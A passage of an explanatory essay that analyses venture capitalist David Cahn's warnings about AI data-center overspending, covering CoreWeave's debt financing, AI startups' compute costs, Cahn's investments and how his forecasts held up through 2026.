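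The news on December 4 fit his argument better. Chip stocks fell another 6.4% after reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue target, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. But on the same day Nvidia confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late because of serious weaknesses in its internal controls, and its shares fell almost 8%.

Investors still backed AI as a whole. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), and its shares hit a new high on the day of OpenAI's bad news. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) reported that chip stocks were still up 35.9% for the year, even after the falls in October and November. Azhar (2026), in *Madness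 and mayhem*, called this "a flight to quality, not a collapse". He estimated that AI revenue was running at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times its level a year earlier, and thought the neoclouds were the weakest part of the industry.

### CoreWeave's debt

CoreWeave signs a long contract with a customer such as Microsoft, then puts the contract and the GPUs for it into a separate company that it calls a "box". Lenders finance the box. The customer's payments go first to running costs and the lenders, and CoreWeave gets what is left. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says a five-year contract typically covers its costs in two and a half years.

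CoreWeave has also borrowed without this security. It issued bonds in June 2026 that paid 9.675%, and by mid-October buyers were demanding a yield of about 15% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). That rise cuts the price of a six-year bond by roughly a fifth. CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% on October 14 (Phillips and Peck, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, 2026). Intrator told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology companies and act irrationally.

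On the podcast that Bao describes, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that CoreWeave had about $35 billion of debt and had to raise another $35 billion for contracts it had already signed. Those contracts fix the price that customers pay, so CoreWeave can't charge them more when its own interest rate rises. It was paying about 8.5% on average. If the next $35 billion cost 15% instead, CoreWeave would pay about $2.3 billion a year more in interest. Its revenue in the third quarter was $3.66 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

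Palihapitiya calculated from the price of insurance on CoreWeave's debt that the company had a 55% chance of defaulting within five years. This probably overstates the danger, because sellers of such insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 23% chance of bankruptcy by the end of 2028, and Palihapitiya himself expected it to find the money.

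CoreWeave has found a good deal of funding. In November it said that it would issue no more unsecured debt at such rates and would collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that it then arranged a $4.3 billion loan to buy GPUs for a contract with Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* that the trading firm Jane Street is buying another $3 billion of shares and warrants, and that CoreWeave says it has now funded its existing contracts through 2027.

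CoreWeave got into trouble through expensive borrowing, at a time when GPUs were scarce. A glut would make things worse, because new customers would pay less and old ones would have a reason to renegotiate. Horowitz recalled that after the internet boom, the price of bandwidth fell from $15 per megabit in 1999 to 50 cents in 2001, ruining companies that had borrowed to buy it. He said this was why his firm doesn't invest in neoclouds, companies like CoreWeave that rent out GPUs. Large customers that prepay CoreWeave take back some of the risk that demand will fall short, which Cahn said in 2024 that they were bearing.

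### Startups that run out of money

In 2024 Cahn expected a crash to cause harm "primarily to investors". He thought founders would be more likely to succeed because computing would be cheaper and they could learn from other people's experiments. In November 2026 he warned that many AI startups might have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt.

He based the warning on what AI startups spend their money on. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have $10 million in revenue and lose $7 million a year. The first is a software company from 2022, which spends $2 million on servers and $15 million on staff. If its investors stop funding it, it can break even by cutting its staff costs to $8 million. The second is an AI startup that spends $15 million on GPUs and $2 million on staff. It would still lose $5 million if it fired everybody. To break even with its current staff,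 without raising prices or limiting use, it would need compute to become 47% cheaper.

A glut might make computing cheaper, but possibly too late for some startups. Investors who stop funding data centers will probably stop funding startups at about the same time, but GPU prices may take many months to fall. Startups that are profitable or have cash could then rent computing cheaply and take customers from those that failed. So Cahn's two forecasts are compatible, but the one from 2024 left out the startups that wouldn't survive long enough to benefit.

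Some startups can adjust more than Cahn suggests. They can train fewer models or switch to cheaper ones, and a16z argues that low gross margins at one moment are a poor guide to whether a business will last. But Cahn doubts that new investors will rescue the weaker startups. He wrote that many venture funds spent their whole budgets in 2026, and that their own backers may not want to put in more.

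The harm would also reach beyond professional investors. According to Video Highlight's summary of the 2025 interview, Cahn said that a crash would mainly hit share prices and damage banks less than in 2008, and that Americans now hold more of their wealth in shares. Earlier that year, he had written about the risk to regional economies that depend on data center construction.

### Cahn's financial interests

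Cahn has invested mostly in the kinds of companies he expects to gain from overbuilding. At Sequoia he has led investments in Clay, Juicebox and Sesame, among others, and at Coatue he led investments in Notion and Hugging Face, according to 20VC. Sequoia has also invested in AI labs, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Cheaper computing would help most of these companies, and if investors put less money into data centers, more might be left for startups. When Cahn listed signs of AI's progress in November 2026, the companies he named included two that Sequoia had backed, Juicebox and the battery maker Form Energy.

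Cahn's warning about bankruptcies is harder to attribute to self-interest, because it could scare investors away from companies like those he has funded. But a venture capitalist with money left to invest benefits from lower valuations.

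## How does his view differ from calling AI hype, and how has it changed?

Cahn can warn of bankruptcies and keep investing in AI because he separates the technology's value from the amount spent on it. He began his 2024 game theory essay for Sequoia by writing that "Will AI change the world" and "Are CapEx levels too high" are different questions. He answers yes to both. In November 2026 he was still objecting that the capex boom had become known as the "AI trade", although capex and AI are not the same thing.

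### An argument about speed

In Cahn's thought experiment, the only AI company is certain that AI will succeed but still builds slowly. Confidence in AI therefore can't fully explain why real companies build so fast, and Cahn thinks competition explains much of the rest. He describes the debate as "about speed, not about magnitude". He concluded that investors can be sure that AI matters and still think the data centers are going up too early, so they don't have to choose between being an "AI bull" and an "AI bear".

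He added that people who believe strongly in AI have more reason to worry, because faster progress makes buildings and chips obsolete sooner. Once the big companies each have a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, they have to find a use for their clusters of 50,000 and 25,000. Some industry experts had told him that nobody would ever train a leading model in the same data center twice.

The older chips turned out to be useful, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, and in 2026 even old ones were scarce. One weakness of the thought experiment is that a company without rivals may move more slowly than is good for its customers, because they have nowhere else to go.

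Even a monopolist might build quickly if customers were already waiting. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center costs $40 billion, half of it for chips, and next year's chips will do twice the work per dollar. Waiting a year would save about $10 billion. If the data center would earn more than that in its first year, after running costs, the company should build now. The right speed depends on how soon customers will pay, so Cahn's two questions are less separate than he suggests, because AI would justify the spending if it changed the world quickly enough.

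### Two other skeptics

The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, in *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), comes much closer than Cahn does to calling AI hype. He says the industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make "single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day", and calls AI's effect on the world economy dubious. He is wrong if he means revenue, because Anthropic's sales alone are much higher, but if he means profit, his view is closer to Cahn's.

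Cahn and Zitron agree about the stock market. Zitron argues that AI share prices can stay high only if the companies spend or earn more every quarter. Cahn wrote in November that each buyer had relied on the next buyer to push up the price. Both also worry about ordinary savers. Zitron reports that shares made up 37.9% of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, and that nine companies tied to AI made up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100. But Cahn thinks that after a crash, startups would put the cheap computing to good use, whereas if Zitron is right about the technology, few people would want it.

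Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, doubts the economics of AI more than the technology. He published a skeptical report on AI in 2024 and revisited it on the bank's podcast in *The AI Investment Boom* (2026). He said he had been wrong about consumers, who adopted AI much faster than he expected, and he called the technology's progress incredible. He had also predicted that the hyperscalers would cut their capex if their shares did badly for long enough, but the shares did badly and the companies raised their capex.

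Covello was still at least as doubtful about the economics as before. He covered chip stocks for 16 years, and in every earlier cycle chip makers did well when their customers did well. This time, he said, they are thriving at the expense of everybody above them in the chain. If those customers don't start to make money, they will eventually buy fewer chips. Cahn would agree with nearly all of this, including Covello's view that companies keep spending because they fear what happens if a rival makes AI profitable first.

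Cahn counts what end customers pay for AI, and in 2024 he called AI revenue a proxy for its value to users. Covello asks whether businesses make or save money by using AI, and he says that in many ways they are losing more on it than they were two years ago. A business that pays $10 million for AI and saves $6 million adds $10 million to the revenue in Cahn's calculation, but it may not renew. Covello's test is therefore stricter, and AI companies could pass Cahn's for a while even if their customers lose money on AI.

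### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

In his first essay, Cahn predicted only that overbuilding would be good in the long term and that things "could get messy" in the short term. By June 2024 he was more definite. He wrote that the AI bubble was reaching a tipping point, that Nvidia's B100 chip would bring "a final surge in demand", and that a reset would come once companies had stockpiled enough chips that they could buy fewer. He also rejected the "delusion" that everyone would get rich because AGI was coming tomorrow, and expected a long road with ups and downs.

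The surge wasn't the last one, as the Nvidia sales behind Cahn's estimates more than doubled over the next two years. He had expected the B100 to cause another shortage, but the 2026 shortage came during record spending rather than at the end of it.

Cahn still believed in August 2024 that the biggest opportunity was in building data centers, according to the agenda for his interview that month, 20VC's *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024). This fits his argument because a company that sells chips or generators gets paid whether or not the end customers arrive. It was also good advice. Covello says that chip makers have captured nearly all the economic value so far.

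In 2025 Cahn turned to AGI. In a June interview he noted that prominent people who had recently forecast AGI for 2026 were now talking about gradual change, according to an automated summary, TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn* (2025). Yet their companies were offering top researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, and he thought their actions revealed more about their beliefs than their statements did.

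Later that year, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, Cahn argued that only AGI could justify the spending companies were proposing. He asked readers to imagine two estimates of the chance of AGI: investors' estimate, implied by how much companies were spending on data centers, and scientists' estimate, based on what they knew about the technology. He thought the two were moving apart because spending was rising while leading researchers had pushed back the dates by which they expected AGI. New models had also improved less than before, despite much larger training clusters.

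Cahn's own game theory is a problem for this argument. If cloud companies build because they fear losing customers to each other, they may spend heavily even if they think AGI is unlikely, so their capex is weak evidence of how likely they think it is. George Lee, who debated Covello on the Goldman Sachs podcast, also suggests a way to pay for the data centers without AGI. He agrees that AI companies couldn't recover the $7–8 trillion he expects them to spend if they only took over existing profits. But he points out that earlier technologies created kinds of business that nobody had imagined, and he thinks AI has to do the same.

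Cahn also thought the rush could delay AGI. The labs were offering PhD students so much money that few could afford to stay at university, and most of the field was working on one approach, scaling up language models and tuning them with reinforcement learning. He wrote that this concentration would prove to be a mistake if AGI needed a scientific breakthrough.

Cahn was wrong about progress slowing, and this became clear within months. Lee says AI coding agents took off at the end of 2025. These agents run on the kind of language model that Cahn thought the labs were relying on too heavily. In July 2026, he attributed that year's jump in capital spending to agents that can work on long tasks.

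### The forecasts for 2026

In *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, Cahn predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centers and AGI, along with fast adoption of AI. An AI data center takes about two years to build, so projects announced in 2024 were due in 2026. They would either open and make computing cheaper or run late. He expected many delays because suppliers hadn't expanded enough. TSMC's revenue, for example, had grown 50% since 2022, but its capital spending only 10%. Skilled workers, generators and cooling units could also run short. He said a telltale sign of delays would be hyperscalers storing new chips because they had nowhere to install them.

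He was right about the suppliers. GPU prices recovered in 2026, and component makers sold out years ahead. Dong Jing reports that new data centers will need about 44 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while the grid is expected to add only about 25. At Cahn's $40 billion per gigawatt, the missing 19 gigawatts would leave $760 billion worth of data centers without grid power, though some could generate their own. But shortages don't prove that projects ran late, because a data center can open on time and fill up immediately. The bottlenecks also didn't stop companies from spending. Hof (2026) writes in *As Anthropic finally files for IPO* that rising risks weren't yet slowing the buildout at the end of October.

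Delays would also make a glut less likely. If TSMC and the generator makers hold back, they force the industry closer to the slow pace that Cahn thought an AI company with no competitors would choose. He presented the delays as a problem for the companies building data centers, but they could spare those companies' investors some of the losses he predicts.

His forecast about AGI did worse. He wrote that the new consensus put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, and he expected this view to spread beyond Silicon Valley during 2026. In January two of his partners, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, announced in Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* that "AGI is here, now." According to Beliūnas's *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (2026), Grady told Boston College's investment committee in September that AGI had arrived in November 2025, a month before Cahn made his forecast.

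The partners partly mean different things by AGI. Grady and Huang call agents that can carry out long tasks "functionally AGI", while Cahn's 2025 essay described "a new godlike intelligence". But they also have different markets in mind. Cahn's $8 trillion for a hundred gigawatts of data centers is $2 trillion a year if the equipment lasts four years, and the industry would have to sell that much AI every year even if AGI has arrived. That is about three times the $650 billion software market. Grady compares AI with a services market worth $10–20 trillion, of which $2 trillion is 10–20%. He could accept all of Cahn's arithmetic and still think that customers will pay.

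Cahn's predictions were most accurate about adoption. He predicted that people would start talking about a "$0 to $1B" club of startups, after the "$0 to $100M" club of 2025. Dong Jing reports in *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人* that by June 2026 Ev Randle, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, was describing AI companies with revenue far above $1 billion. Randle added that these companies hadn't yet shown that they could make money on each sale, or that rivals couldn't copy their products. He also said that developers at companies in Benchmark's portfolio were each spending $3,000 a month on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That shows strong demand, but some of the money presumably came from the companies' investors and could disappear if they stopped investing.

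### From July to November 2026

By July Cahn was more impressed by AI's revenue than he had ever been, because of Anthropic and AI coding. He repeated a rumor that Anthropic's annual run rate had reached $60 billion, up from a little over $5 billion when he wrote about AGI in 2025, and said that "we should all stand in awe". He also called his calculation "consistent and predictive", because his two methods kept giving the same answer. But both methods measure the same spending, so their agreement suggests that his estimate of data center costs is about right, not that revenue will fall short.

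Cahn still had doubts about AGI. In an August interview on the Big Technology Podcast, he discussed why it might be further away and argued that companies kept spending because they were pursuing it. That month, his firm committed $10 billion to AI and to bringing manufacturing, defense and energy production back home. *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’* (Dina, 2026) describes this as the biggest bet in the firm's 54-year history.

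In November Cahn wrote that AI's capabilities were "jumping upwards". He said AI could now design chips and circuit boards and do battery research at PhD level, and that a demonstration of hardware engineering had reminded him of the first AI coding demonstration he saw, in early 2024. He said that as an early-stage investor he sees such evidence at least six months before the market does. He still thought the fall in share prices was "probably just the beginning". He conceded that he might be "too early yet again" in hoping that AI was about to transform the economy.

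### Can events prove him wrong?

Cahn's opinion of AI's progress has changed a good deal, but his opinion of capex has hardly changed. In 2025 he cited slow progress as a reason to doubt the spending, and in 2026 he called the spending unsustainable even though progress was fast. He could fairly reply that capex had roughly doubled in the meantime, but AI revenue grew even faster, so by his own measure the case for the spending had improved.

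He has also never given a date for a crash. In October 2025 he cited the writer Nassim Taleb's view that people can see that a bubble is fragile but can't predict when it will burst, according to Video Highlight's automated summary of the interview. He does admit when narrower forecasts fail, as when he conceded in the same interview that Meta hadn't done as well as he had predicted a year earlier. His main warning is much harder to check, because he can say that the real fall is still to come if AI shares recover in 2027, and high interest rates may be to blame if they keep falling.

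The required revenue also rises with each year of higher capex, but the requirement for equipment already bought is fixed. Cahn puts it at roughly $750 billion a year for everything bought since ChatGPT's release. If AI revenue passes that level in the next year or two, capex stops growing, and the companies that own the data centers still earn a decent profit after depreciation, he will have been wrong about the equipment bought through 2026. If capex keeps growing, the newer equipment will need a share of the revenue too, and the test will be harder to apply because nobody can tell which year's chips earned a particular payment.

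Covello is more likely than Cahn to be proved wrong, because he sets deadlines. In June 2026 he said AI might have a problem if people were still explaining after another two years that it was early. His interviewer reminded him that in 2024 he had allowed 18 months to two years, and Covello admitted that the situation had lasted longer than he expected. Cahn can't miss a deadline in this way, but his warning is also less useful to an investor deciding when to sell.
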